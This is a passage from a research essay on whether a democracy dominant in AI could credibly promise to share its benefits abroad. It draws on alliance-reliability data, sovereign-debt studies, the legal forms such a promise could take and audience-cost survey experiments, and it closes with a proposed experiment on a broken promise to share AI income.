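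Defence pacts with more democratic members were more likely to limit when members had to fight, although this result is less certain. Of the 260 pacts in the data, 45 percent applied only in certain circumstances. In SEATO, a Cold War alliance for Southeast Asia, the United States limited its duty to fight to cases of "communist aggression", so it did not have to defend Pakistan against India.

This is awkward for Lipson, because if democracies trust each other most, we might expect them to make each other the firmest promises. Perhaps partners who trust each other need less on paper. Chiba and colleagues think instead that the leaders are protecting themselves. In their view, democracies keep their alliance promises partly because breaking them is damaging and partly because democracies avoid promises they may not want to keep. The alliance records, then, mostly cover promises that democracies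 chose with care, and are weaker evidence of whether a democracy would keep a promise it badly wanted to break.

By the same reasoning, leaders who can foresee when they will be willing to act should write limited promises, and those who cannot should write flexible ones. Nobody knows what AI will be worth in ten years, so a democracy would probably choose flexible promises, as the United States has so far done in Pax Silica.

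A careful promise could be more definite than that. It might name the recipients, last ten years, cover older AI models instead of the newest, and let the president suspend deliveries in an emergency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which China threatens war over American AI, and the two governments agree to slow its development under Chinese monitoring. As part of the deal, China might receive the previous generation of models or a payment out of American growth.

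A president could easily keep such a promise, since the United States would stay ahead. How much China gained would depend on the speed of progress. If each generation were only slightly better than the last, China would be nearly level. But if AI systems were rapidly improving their successors, being one generation behind might leave China unable to defend itself. Relying on the emergency clause would also be dangerous, because the dominant state would decide what counted as an emergency.

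A broad promise with no way out would be better evidence of good faith from a democracy than from a state that expected no penalty for breaking it. Some democratic leaders might want to make such a promise. Chiba and colleagues mention research suggesting that leaders who favour cooperation, and fear losing office to opponents who do not, choose strong commitments to bind their successors. A president who believed in sharing AI and expected to lose the next election would have that motive.

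### What lenders have learned about democracies

A government that borrows abroad makes a promise much like benefit-sharing, because it commits to paying foreigners for years and they have little power to make it pay. In *The Democratic Advantage*, Schultz and Weingast (2003) argue that lenders place more trust in governments with limited powers, because creditors in such countries can punish leaders who default. These governments can therefore borrow more, which helps them in long rivalries such as the Cold War and Britain's struggle with France. The argument builds on the history of England after 1688, when Parliament became strong enough to stop the king from repudiating debts on his own.

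The results of later tests conflict. *Sovereign Debt and Regime Type* (Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh, 2012) found that democracies had their largest advantage in access to credit. Between 1987 and 2003, counting each country once a year, the main agencies rated the debt of 67 percent of democracies but only 17 percent of autocracies. Most of the rated autocracies were oil-rich kingdoms such as Kuwait or important emerging markets such as China. Earlier researchers had looked only at rated countries, so they compared ordinary democracies with unusually creditworthy autocracies. When Beaulieu and colleagues corrected for this, they found that democracies also got better ratings, but only if they did not hold income per person constant in the usual way. They defend this choice by arguing that democracy itself makes countries richer. A sceptic could answer that lenders trust countries because they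 are rich, in which case a rich autocracy would be just as good a risk.

Other studies found no democratic advantage. Saiegh, one of the three, had earlier found that among 80 developing countries between 1971 and 1997, democracies were more likely than autocracies to reschedule their debts and paid about the same interest. Tuncer and Weller (2022), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and Sovereign Debt*, studied 27 borrowing countries between 1870 and 1913 and found that democracies paid 5.7 percent more on their debt. One proposed explanation is that poorer citizens who gain the vote have less stake in repayment than the wealthy. But Funke, Ho and Tsang (2025), in *Re-examining democratization's impact on foreign borrowing costs*, reanalysed that dataset and another from the period with better methods and found no statistically reliable effect of democracy in either direction. News of war and instability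 affected borrowing costs far more.

Lenders may care about institutions only when money is scarce. Ballard-Rosa, Mosley and Wellhausen (2019), in *Contingent Advantage?*, examined about 245,000 bond issues by 131 governments. Democracies found it easier than autocracies to sell bonds when money was scarce worldwide, but investors paid little attention to politics when it was plentiful. The advantage came from limits on the executive and from open policymaking, while elections made no consistent difference. Cormier (2022) found that developing countries that were open about their public debts were more creditworthy, and that regime type hardly mattered after accounting for this openness. If AI recipients think like lenders, they should care more about whether the promiser publishes what it owes and what it has delivered than about whether it holds elections.

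Competition may weaken the advantage further. Ahuja, Mosley and Rosendorff (2026), in *The Other China Shock*, report that the democratic advantage in tight markets disappears once they account for Chinese lending to developing countries. However, two rows in their draft are probably swapped. Before they account for Chinese lending, the estimate is 0.092 for the democratic advantage in selling any bonds at all and −0.001 for oil income. Afterward, the figures are −0.001 and 0.089. If the rows are swapped, the advantage hardly changed. It is still plausible that competition weakens the advantage, and this would apply to AI today, since a country that can get good models from China has less need to trust Washington. American dominance would remove that alternative.

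Hansen (2023) argues in *The democratic (dis)advantage* that democracies find it harder than autocracies to pass the unpopular measures that repaying debt in a crisis can require. An AI leader would rarely need such measures during a boom, so in this respect the debt record may understate democracies' ability to keep promises to share AI benefits.

In other ways, a promise to repay debt is easier to keep than a promise to share AI income. Lenders' strongest punishment is to refuse new loans, and a country with AI dominance might not need any. Lenders also often have political influence in the country that owes them. Nikhil Kalyanpur identifies this as the assumption behind Schultz and Weingast's theory, and it fits modern developing countries badly. *What we can learn from the early history of sovereign debt* (2015) contrasts the belief that good institutions are enough with the belief that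 it matters who controls them, and the early history supports the second. Foreign recipients of AI income would have no control over the US government. They would be safer if Americans held the same claims, such as shares of the same class in AI companies, because a general default would then hurt voters, though a government could still cancel only the foreigners' shares.

### Who could cancel an AI-sharing promise

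An American government could make the promise in several legal forms, which differ in who has to agree to end it.

| Form | Who must agree to make it | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | In practice the president alone, unless Congress has forbidden it |
| Statute | Both houses and the president, usually with 60 senators to end debate | The same people, by passing a new law |
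| Executive agreement that Congress approves | Both houses and the president | Usually the president, though lawyers disagree about some cases |
| Executive agreement by the president alone | The president | Any later president |
| Political declaration | The president or an authorised official | Nobody needs to, because it creates no legal duty |

A treaty is harder to make than a statute but can be easier to end. The US Constitution requires the Senate's consent to join a treaty but has no rule for leaving one. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether President Carter could end a defence treaty with Taiwan without the Senate, and later presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority. In 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids the president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress, but no court has ruled on it.

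A statute protects recipients better against a president who changes policy, because repealing it requires other people's votes. But the president's officials carry it out, and they can quietly default on this or any other binding form of commitment without cancelling anything. Martin finds that Congress can also obstruct implementation, so presidents cannot escape it by choosing executive agreements over treaties.

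Putting the promise under an international organisation would add only a little. Martin (2017), in *International institutions*, argues that such bodies can impose only limited penalties on members that break their commitments. They work better as signals, since a state that accepts demanding conditions to join shows that it is serious. But like other sacrifices made up front, those conditions would not restrain the United States once it was dominant.

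The strongest promise short of a constitutional amendment would combine a treaty with a statute that pays the recipients without an annual vote and bars the president from withdrawing alone. The treaty would need 67 votes if all senators voted, and winning that many would probably require narrowing the promise. A later Congress and president could still repeal the statute, since one Congress cannot bind the next. Only a constitutional amendment would prevent that, and it requires the approval of two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states.

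## Survey experiments: do voters punish broken promises to foreigners?

Theory does not establish how many voters would object if a president broke a promise to foreigners, and election results cannot settle the question because people vote on many issues at once. Political scientists therefore describe hypothetical crises to members of the public and compare their answers. Most use a design that Tomz introduced in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007).

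All participants read that a foreign country has invaded its neighbour. Some then read that the US president says the United States will stay out, and it does. Others read that the president threatens to send troops, the invasion continues, and no troops go. Tomz assigned the versions at random, so the groups are alike on average. The neighbour gets no help in either version, so if approval is lower in the second, the empty threat is the likely reason. Tomz also randomly varied the invader's type of government, motives and strength, so that the results would not depend on one kind of crisis.

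Approval was 16 points lower when the president backed down, and the drop was larger if the president had escalated the crisis first. Most of those who disapproved worried about the country's reputation, and only a minority objected to the dishonesty itself. Concern about reputation would fade with dominance, so that minority might be the only voters who would still defend a promise to share AI dominance.

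A 16-point drop in approval also doesn't mean a 16-point drop in votes. The survey question covers one crisis, and respondents have just read about the broken threat in a few plain sentences. Snyder and Borghard (*The Cost of Empty Threats*, 2011) doubt that real news coverage would make a broken threat so obvious. A 2019 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, points out that people dislike inconsistent politicians in general, so the drop may have little to do with foreign policy. This second objection matters less for AI, since a general dislike of politicians who break their word would also protect promises to foreigners.

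The drop in approval should also be compared with the approval a president would lose by following through. Tomz's design cannot show whether voters punish an empty threat more than a war, so Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, measured approval after every outcome, including war. A president who keeps a promise to share AI may be unpopular too.

### Presidents who promise to stay out

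Levy and colleagues reused Tomz's invasion scenario but added versions in which the president says that the United States will stay out and then sends troops. They recruited 2,226 Americans online in the summer of 2014, about 370 for each of six versions. The table shows how many approved of the president.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval if the president cited new information |
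|---|---|---|---|
| "We will stay out" | Stayed out | 51% | not asked |
| Threatened to send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Threatened to send troops | Sent troops | 53% | not asked |
| "We will stay out" | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

The president lost 12 points (53 against 41) for breaking the pledge to stay out, about half the loss from the empty threat. With the margin of error, the loss was between 4 and 19 points. Respondents worried mainly about whether other countries would believe American promises in future, and less about the president's competence.

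Presidents could avoid most of the penalty by giving a reason. Some respondents read that the president had received new intelligence and that military experts agreed with the change of course. Among these respondents, the penalty for going to war after promising not to shrank to 2 points, indistinguishable from zero. A president who dropped a threat for this reason was more popular than one who had never made one. In a follow-up, Levy and colleagues tested the intelligence and the experts' agreement separately, and each reduced the penalty on its own.

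A president who wanted to stop sharing AI could easily find such a reason. Officials could say that a recipient had let a model leak, or that the models on offer were more dangerous than anyone had realised. The evidence would probably be secret, so neither voters nor recipients could check it.

Levy and colleagues suggest that respondents punished leaders less for breaking the pledge to stay out because it was vaguer. It had no conditions, and respondents may have taken it to mean "for now". Washington's current AI offers are at least as vague.

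It isn't certain that voters punish leaders for breaking a pledge of restraint. Kai Quek found a penalty in 2017, using a similar design, but Takei and Paolino could not reproduce it when they repeated the experiment of Levy and colleagues in 2023. The result may depend on when and where researchers ask. More evidence is coming from the Philippines. *Public Opinions in the Philippines about a Taiwan Crisis* (Bernardo and Nguyen Cao, 2026) describes a September 2025 survey on whether Philippine leaders would be punished politically for supporting American-led action over Taiwan. Bernardo and Nguyen Cao were still analysing the experimental part in June 2026.

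### Voters who would rather break the promise

Keeping a pledge to stay out of a war requires no sacrifice from most voters, but sharing AI would take away something they might want to keep, as a trade agreement does when it exposes their employers to foreign competition. In *Promises or Policies*, Chaudoin (2014) tested whether people care about a broken agreement when they already have a view on the policy.

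About 3,500 Americans read about a fictional firm, Arena Inc., that was losing customers to cheaper metal brackets from Europe. In the story, the president restricted imports to protect the firm's workers. Some respondents read that the restrictions violated free trade agreements and that Europe would sue. Others read that the restrictions would eliminate jobs at construction companies. A third group read a vague objection with no content, and the rest read no objection.

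In an August 2012 draft, Chaudoin reports that 69 percent of respondents approved of the trade restrictions when they read no objection, and 58 percent when they read that the restrictions broke an agreement. The other two objections made no reliable difference. But most of the 11-point drop came from people with no opinion on trade, whose approval fell by 14 points. Approval fell by 5 points among supporters of free trade and by 6 among protectionists, 89 percent of whom still approved after reading about the broken agreement.

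These subgroups are small, so the difference between a 14-point drop and a 5-point drop could be due to chance. Another of Chaudoin's comparisons is harder to dismiss. People's views on trade explained only 7 percent of the variation in approval, but that was about eleven times as much as the objection they had read explained.

Chaudoin sees the same pattern outside experiments, in Kenya. The country joined the International Criminal Court in 2005, and in 2011 the court began proceedings against six politicians over violence that followed an election. Kenya's promise to the court covered the whole country, but support for the proceedings varied by region. In a January 2012 poll, 82 percent of people in the western region of Nyanza were happy that the court was pursuing the politicians, compared with 44 percent in the Central region, where support for the incumbent was strongest.

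Voters who have never thought about sending AI income abroad resemble Chaudoin's respondents without an opinion, so they might well mind a broken promise. But they would probably form a view once the payments were large and a candidate campaigned against them. Chaudoin simulated this in a second survey by first asking some people about unemployment and jobs lost to cheap foreign labour. Among those people, news of the broken agreements reduced support for the president by only 2 points, compared with 10 among the others.

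In a third survey, of about 500 people, Chaudoin tested possible reasons for the disapproval. Some respondents read that the president would be going back on America's word, some that the World Trade Organization would rule against the United States, and some that Europe would retaliate. Each argument lowered approval by 10 to 12 points. Retaliation, which a dominant country would have little reason to fear, had the strongest effect. The effect of the broken promise narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

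### When a government delivers part of what it promised

A government could easily keep only part of a promise to share AI, and the closest parallel is climate policy. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz asked 2,884 Americans in 2018 to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut its carbon emissions by 25 percent.

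If the government then did nothing, only 17 percent approved. If it cut emissions by 5 percent, a fifth of what it had promised, 64 percent approved. Keeping the whole pledge raised approval only to 73 percent.

Foreign criticism greatly reduced approval of a government that had kept only part of its promise. When respondents read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself, approval of the 5 percent cut fell from 64 to 42 percent. Criticism hardly changed approval of a government that had done nothing or had kept its pledge in full. So if other countries criticised only a government that fell short, that government could gain about 30 points by keeping the whole promise instead of a fifth of it. Criticism from US allies had no significantly greater effect than criticism from other countries.

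The government could repair some of the damage. When criticised for the 5 percent cut, it lost 22 points if it stayed silent but only 8 if it apologised and said it would do more. Telling other countries that they had no right to meddle did little to help.

Party loyalty affected the answers but not their direction. Criticism of the 5 percent cut lowered approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Republicans were also 5 points more favourable to the full cut when foreigners complained that it was too small. Still, a president who cared only about Republican voters would have gained 22 points by keeping the whole pledge when foreigners criticised a shortfall, and 7 points when they didn't.

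Everyone in this experiment read that the United States had made the pledge, so the experiment cannot separate dislike of a broken promise from support for cutting emissions. Many Americans want lower emissions for their own sake, and probably fewer would want to send AI income abroad for its own sake. The result on partial delivery is more likely to apply to promises about AI. A president who sent a fifth of the promised computing power might get most of the credit for generosity unless the recipients complained in public, and they would have good reason to keep quiet while waiting for the next shipment.

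### What foreigners expect voters to do

Punishing leaders at home for broken promises reassures foreigners only if they expect it. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada 2026) tested this expectation on 1,404 Americans in October 2025, with the United States as the target of the threat. In the scenario, set in 2035, Country A wants an American military base removed from a neighbouring country. Its leader either makes no threat, or threatens to remove the base by force and then does nothing. Some respondents read that Country A had an elected government, and others that a dictator ran it.

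Respondents expected the empty threat to lower the leader's approval by 27.1 points among the people of a democracy and by 30.0 points in a dictatorship. They also found threats from democracies and dictators about equally believable. A threat raised the share who expected an attack by 22 points if it came from a democracy and by 24 if from a dictator. Neither difference is statistically significant. The tests that Takei and colleagues report imply a margin of error of about 10 points either way on each comparison, so they could have missed a modest advantage for democracies, but probably not one larger than 8 points.

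That is direct evidence against the idea that foreigners trust a democracy's word more because its voters can punish the leader, but it has limits. Respondents said whether the people of Country A would disapprove, but not whether those people could do anything about it. They were also members of the public, not officials whose job is to judge such threats. And the experiment was about threats rather than promises. People may find a dictator's threat believable because they expect dictators to be aggressive, and the same expectation would make them doubt a dictator's promise to be generous.

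The respondents may have been right that dictators' subjects dislike empty threats. Several experiments in China, including one by Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe, suggest that Chinese citizens also disapprove of leaders who back down, and a recent experiment in Russia had similar results. Neither country has competitive elections in which citizens could act on their disapproval.

Foreigners can also judge a country by its record of keeping promises. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup. Half also read that the buildup broke an earlier commitment, China's to a peaceful rise or Japan's to military restraint. Reading about the broken commitment reduced the share who would believe future Chinese commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan the drop was 5 points, too small to rule out chance. But the broken commitment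 did not reduce trust in the government, or willingness to work with it, more for China than for Japan.

So Americans forgave an ally more easily than a rival, at least when they judged its future promises. By that logic, Beijing would draw harsher conclusions from an American default than Tokyo would. But Tokyo might be less forgiving than the Americans were, because Japan's buildup arguably made Americans safer, whereas an American default on AI would cost the Japanese money.

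Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, also found that Americans trusted a Chinese assurance less after learning that China had broken its commitments in a different dispute. The loss of trust did not depend on how powerful China was in the scenario. This is mildly reassuring about the power-shift problem, but a powerful China in a dispute over islands is very different from a state that nobody can resist.

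Whether deliveries grow or shrink over time may matter too. Han expects people to see growing cooperation from an adversary as a sign of commitment and shrinking cooperation as a sign of fading resolve, and tested this on 2,324 Americans in 2025. If that is right, Washington would be more believable starting with small deliveries and increasing them each year than starting with a large one and cutting back.

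### Why real crises show so little punishment

Researchers who look for audience costs in real crises find very few. Snyder and Borghard examined the crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened autocracies and found none in which a public that opposed war punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few cases where audience costs played some part, the public had wanted a hard line from the start. They class the Suez crisis of 1956, which involved an unusually clear ultimatum and a show of force, as a case in which the leader backed down and the public did not punish him.

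They also found that leaders avoid threats that would tie their hands. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises, by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, found no threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have. When leaders did commit themselves, the public often already wanted them to. In 1898 the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his correspondence with France over Fashoda, on the Nile, which made it hard for him to retreat, but the public and part of his cabinet were already demanding that he stand firm.

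The historian Marc Trachtenberg came to similar conclusions in 2012. He argued that even when democratic leaders commit themselves publicly, their opponents ignore it, and that other factors better explain how crises end. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, Khrushchev does not seem to have taken Kennedy's domestic politics seriously. Slantchev replied that the theory makes no claim about which type of government can generate audience costs, so showing that democracies lack them does not refute it. This defense preserves the theory but gives up the claim that matters here, that a democracy's promises should be more credible.

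The statistical evidence has also weakened. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, re-examined the data researchers most often use to show that democracies make more effective threats, and found few successful democratic threats in it. Snyder and Borghard include Schultz's work among the studies that use such data, so his finding that targets used force less often against democracies deserves less weight.

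Defenders of the theory say that penalties in the historical record should be small even if audience costs are large. Suppose that ten leaders are tempted to bluff, and that backing down would cost five of them 40 points of approval and the other five only 5 points. The first five don't bluff, so they either make no threat or make one they mean. The others bluff, some get caught, and the historical record contains only 5-point penalties. A historian would conclude that audience costs are small, although they average 22.5 points across the ten leaders and the 40-point penalties were the ones that deterred bluffing. This selection effect is the main reason Tomz and others turned to surveys, in which the researcher decides who backs down.

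The argument is sound, but it only explains why evidence might be missing. If audience costs were small for everybody, the record would look much the same. Snyder and Borghard add that a threat gains force from audience costs only if the leader runs some risk of incurring them, and that leaders do sometimes get caught, so some heavy penalties should be visible. If hidden penalties were making democratic threats effective, those threats should also succeed more often, and Downes and Sechser found surprisingly weak evidence of that. Takei and colleagues answer that a rival may give way to a democracy before any crisis begins, in which case nobody records a threat. But the selection effect can then explain away almost any result, and it is difficult to say what evidence would count against the theory.

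One solution is to treat the disputes that states avoid as evidence. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimate each country's audience costs from a model of when it does and does not start disputes. They find that a free press and the rules for appointing and removing the executive matter in addition to regime type. The estimates depend on the model being right, but they fit the studies of government debt in which openness and limits on the executive mattered more than elections.

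The alliance records suggest that the selection effect applies to promises too. But a president who promises to share AI dominance cannot know how much breaking that promise will later be worth, so the usual caution about making promises would work badly, and voters might have to punish a broken promise, which they have rarely had to do before.

### An experiment on a promise to share AI

None of these experiments covers AI, or a promise that costs voters money year after year. Tomz's design could be adapted to cover both. Respondents would read that in 2035 the United States has by far the strongest AI in the world and is growing rich from it. In one version, the president never promised to share the income and does not share it. In another, the president promised other countries a share in return for their cooperation, received the cooperation, and then stopped paying. In a third, the president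 made the same promise and is still paying.

Comparing the first two versions would measure the penalty for breaking the promise, and the third would show whether that penalty is large enough to make keeping the promise more popular than breaking it. Suppose that 60 percent approve of the president who never promised, 45 percent of the one who stopped paying, and 40 percent of the one who still pays. The president who broke the promise would be 15 points less popular than the one who never made it, but 5 points more popular than the one who kept it.

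The versions should also differ in who receives the money, since respondents might answer very differently about Japan, Kenya and China. It would also be useful to vary whether any other country could still retaliate, which would test directly whether the penalty shrinks with dominance. Detecting a 10-point reduction in the penalty would take four groups of about 780 people, or some 3,100 in all, more than twice as many as Takei and colleagues recruited. Detecting a 5-point reduction would take about 12,500. Further versions could give the president an excuse, or replace the president with a successor who campaigned against sharing.

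A matching survey in the recipient countries would ask people whether they expect the payments to continue for ten years, and would vary whether a democracy or an autocracy made the promise. Officials would be better respondents than the general public, though they are harder to recruit.

Even then, American respondents would be guessing how they would feel in a country much richer than any they have known. Respondents give up nothing by favouring generosity in a survey, so a small penalty for default would be more informative than a large one.

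## Alliance records: do democracies keep their word in war?

Alliance treaties offer evidence about real governments, whereas survey respondents judge imaginary presidents. Wars have forced many governments to keep or break their treaty promises, and since the 1980s political scientists have compared what allies signed with what they did when war came. These comparisons measure reliability (whether governments kept their promises), not credibility (whether others believed them). An alliance is a demanding promise because keeping it can mean going to war for another country.

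### How researchers decide whether an ally kept its promise

Most recent studies use the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) project, which lists military alliances formed between 1815 and 2018. An alliance counts if officials of at least two independent states signed a written agreement to help each other in a military conflict, stay neutral in one, refrain from fighting each other, or consult in a crisis. Informal understandings do not count, even between close partners.

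Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, explains how researchers calculate how often allies honour these treaties. They start with a list of wars and look up each warring state's alliances. For each alliance, they check whether the war met the treaty's conditions for action (the *casus foederis*). A pact that covers only attacks in Europe, for instance, creates no duty when a member is fighting in Asia. If the war met the conditions, they score the promise as honoured when an ally fought on its partner's side or stayed neutral, as the treaty required, and as violated when the ally fought against its partner or failed to send the help it owed. One war can trigger several alliances, and each gets its own score.

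These scores depend on how researchers read a treaty and on where they draw the line between helping and not helping. In one widely used dataset, a state counts as taking part in a war only if it lost at least 100 soldiers or sent at least 1,000. An ally that sent weapons, money or intelligence instead of troops gets the same score as one that did nothing.

### How often allies keep their promises

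The earliest estimates were low. In 1980 Alan Sabrosky found that allies had honoured 27 percent of alliances that faced a war, and Randolph Siverson and Joel King put the figure at 23 percent. These studies measured reliability by whether states joined their allies' wars, so a state that had promised only to consult could be counted as unreliable if it did not fight.

When Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) looked at what each treaty required and when, the rate rose to 74.5 percent. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds (2003) then used treaty obligations from 1816 to 1944 to study who breaks such promises and why. Wars had triggered 143 obligations, of which the allies met about 75 percent and violated about 36.

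Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the period to 2003 in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018) and found that allies had honoured 50 percent of their commitments. For defence pacts, which promise help to a member under attack, the rate was 41 percent overall and 14 percent after 1945 (6 of 43 cases). These figures imply a rate of 61 percent before 1945 (36 of 59 cases).

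The newest estimate is higher again. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, updated the data, tried several coding rules, and estimated that allies fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two centuries. They also found a lower rate after the Second World War, particularly for alliances with many members, but they traced the low rate for those alliances to a few closely related cases.

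| Study | Period | Share of promises honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | 27% |
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | 23% |
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816–1944 | 74.5% |
| Leeds | 1816–1944 | about 75% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all alliances | 1816–2003 | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 1816–1944 | 61% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 1945–2003 | 14% |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | about 200 years | about two-thirds |

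Chiba, Johnson and Leeds also count in two ways, by alliance and by ally. Suppose an enemy attacks one member of a five-member pact, and three of the other four go to its aid. A researcher who treats the alliance as a single promise might record one violation, while one who counts each ally would record three promises kept and one broken. The difference matters for Pax Silica, whose signatories promise access to AI jointly. If American deliveries stopped while Japan and the Netherlands continued theirs, the group's record by ally would look excellent, but recipients would have lost most of what they were promised.

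### Why the rate fell after 1945

Part of the fall comes from how researchers scored particular cases. New Zealand fought in the Korean War, but Berkemeier and Fuhrmann scored its pact with Australia and the United States as violated because they used an early version of a war dataset that did not list New Zealand as a participant. Storm points out that the corrected version would reverse the score.

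The case of Taiwan in 1958 is harder to judge. In August that year, mainland Chinese forces began shelling Kinmen, a Taiwanese-held island about two kilometres off the mainland coast, and tried to cut off its supplies. The United States, which had a defence treaty with Taiwan, escorted Taiwanese supply boats and sent artillery and air-to-air missiles. The missiles helped Taiwanese pilots win a series of air battles. The supply crisis ended by late September, Beijing declared a ceasefire on 6 October, and Taiwan kept the island. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count this as an American violation because the United States did not join the fighting. But the treaty required the United States only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", and its aid to Taiwan arguably met that requirement.

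Changing both scores would raise the post-1945 rate from 14 to 19 percent. The Arab League's pact appears in the list as a violation seven times, from the Sinai war of 1956 to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Leaving out the pact as well would raise the rate to 22 percent. So these corrections explain only a little of the fall from 61 percent.

Another explanation is that the alliances tested in war are now less representative of alliances in general. If a potential attacker expects an ally to fight, it may not attack, and then the alliance never enters the data. Alliances that fail to deter attackers are probably weaker than the rest, so a rate based on them would understate how reliable alliances are in general. Storm calculates that wars between states tested 53 percent of the defence alliances active before 1945, but only 19 percent of those active afterwards. NATO has never been tested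 by a war between states. Its members invoked their mutual defence clause after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that case does not count because al-Qaeda is not a state.

The post-1945 list also includes few democracies. Many of the violators were Arab monarchies and dictatorships, Soviet allies, or new states in Africa and the former Soviet Union. The low rate is therefore weak evidence about whether democracies kept their word less often than they used to.

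Storm found five cases on the list in which the United States owed help to another country, and Berkemeier and Fuhrmann score all five as violations. Two concern Taiwan, in 1954–55 and 1958. Two come from the Football War of 1969 between El Salvador and Honduras. The United States had promised in separate pacts to defend both countries, so it could not have fought for one without fighting the other. The last is the 1971 war in which India defeated Pakistan, which had signed an agreement with the United States in 1959.

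A foreign government should not conclude from this that American promises are worthless, since two of the five could hardly have been kept and another is disputed. It could reasonably conclude that the United States likes promises that leave it free to choose its response. Almost all of its two-country defence treaties since the war contain the phrase about constitutional processes used in the treaty with Taiwan. Its current AI offers are even vaguer, so researchers using the same method would struggle to say when Washington had broken one.

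Other allies may not want the United States to keep every promise. According to research on the first Taiwan crisis, summarised by Harvard's Belfer Center, too much loyalty to one ally can damage alliances with others. Similarly, Japan might be alarmed if the United States kept a promise to give China powerful AI models.

### Whether democracies do better

Leeds finds that non-democracies were more likely than democracies to violate their alliance treaties, and that major powers were more likely to do so than minor ones. She argues that non-democracies and major powers have less to lose by breaking a promise, because non-democratic leaders face milder consequences at home and major powers can more easily manage without their partners' trust.

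The United States is both a democracy and a major power, so the two findings give opposite predictions about its reliability. It also hardly appears in Leeds's data, which cover treaties only through 1944, because it avoided alliances from 1800 until the 1940s. Her study includes few democracies, and most of them are European.

In the master's thesis *Are Democracies More or Less Likely to Abrogate Alliances?*, Harrison (2013) studied alliances from 1816 to 1991 and counted a violation only if a partner had called on the treaty and not received what it was owed. Harrison found little support for existing theories of how democracies behave in alliances. This is weak evidence, because violations are so rare that a moderate difference between democracies and other states would be easy to miss.

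The most direct challenge to the democratic advantage is Gartzke and Gleditsch's *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). Earlier researchers had noticed that alliances between democracies last longer and inferred that democracies are more reliable. Gartzke and Gleditsch object that an alliance can last for decades without being tested. They argue that shifting majorities and interest groups make democracies less likely to honor their commitments when called on.

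Majorities can shift even when no voter has a change of heart. Suppose an enemy has attacked an ally, and the country has three equally large groups of voters:

- Hawks want to fight, would settle for sending weapons, and like staying out least.
- Moderates want to send weapons, would rather stay out than fight, and like fighting least.
- Sceptics want to stay out, but if the country gets involved, they want it to fight and not to take half-measures.

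Hawks and sceptics prefer fighting to sending weapons. Hawks and moderates prefer sending weapons to staying out. Moderates and sceptics prefer staying out to fighting. Whatever the government does, its opponents can propose something else that two-thirds of voters like better. The same problem could arise with a promise to share AI if voters had to choose between giving foreigners money, models or nothing.

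Interest groups can have a similar effect. A treaty may matter a great deal to a few companies and almost nothing to most voters until it affects them. American chipmakers that wanted to sell abroad might persuade the US government to promise other countries access to AI hardware. A few years later, companies that wanted the same chips for their own data centres might persuade it to withdraw that access.

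Leeds's results are the best reply to Gartzke and Gleditsch, because she looked at what states did after a war had triggered their obligations, and democracies still kept them more often. Martin's argument about legislatures, discussed earlier, is another reply, since a law can outlast a shift in public opinion. Democracies also tend to write cautious treaties, so they may have allowed for changes of opinion before they signed. That would not help the recipient of an unusually bold promise.

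Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, argue that democracies seem reliable because they tend to be in peaceful regions, where allies have little reason to break their word. They model a country's type of government together with the danger it faces, using data on how alliances ended between 1920 and 2001, and conclude that danger accounts for the difference in reliability.

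An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose states break 5 percent of alliances in peaceful regions and 30 percent in dangerous ones, whatever their type of government. Democracies have 100 alliances, 80 of them in peaceful regions. Autocracies also have 100, but 80 of theirs are in dangerous regions. Democracies would then break 10 alliances and autocracies 25, even though both were equally reliable in the same circumstances.

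In a blog post about the article, Nieman and Gibler cite France's abandonment of Czechoslovakia in 1938. France had promised to defend it, and both countries were democracies, but the danger from Germany had grown. Czechoslovakia gave up its border regions without fighting, so there was no war to trigger the treaty. Methods that start from a list of wars therefore miss one of the best-known promises that a democracy has broken.

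Nieman and Gibler's claim that nobody tests democratic promises does not explain Leeds's result, because she compared only obligations that wars had triggered. Her result does not rule out that wars tested democracies in easier circumstances, however. Nieman and Gibler's data also cover how alliances ended, not whether allies fought when called on. A government can abandon a partner in war without cancelling the treaty, or cancel a treaty that nobody has tested.

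Democracy and peace may also cause each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. Nieman and Gibler think that peace helps countries become democratic, because states that face no threat have less need for large armies and concentrated power. If democracies also make their regions more peaceful, Nieman and Gibler's model attributes to peace some of the effect of democracy. Either way, a recipient of AI benefits should consider both how the promiser is governed and what pressure it will be under.

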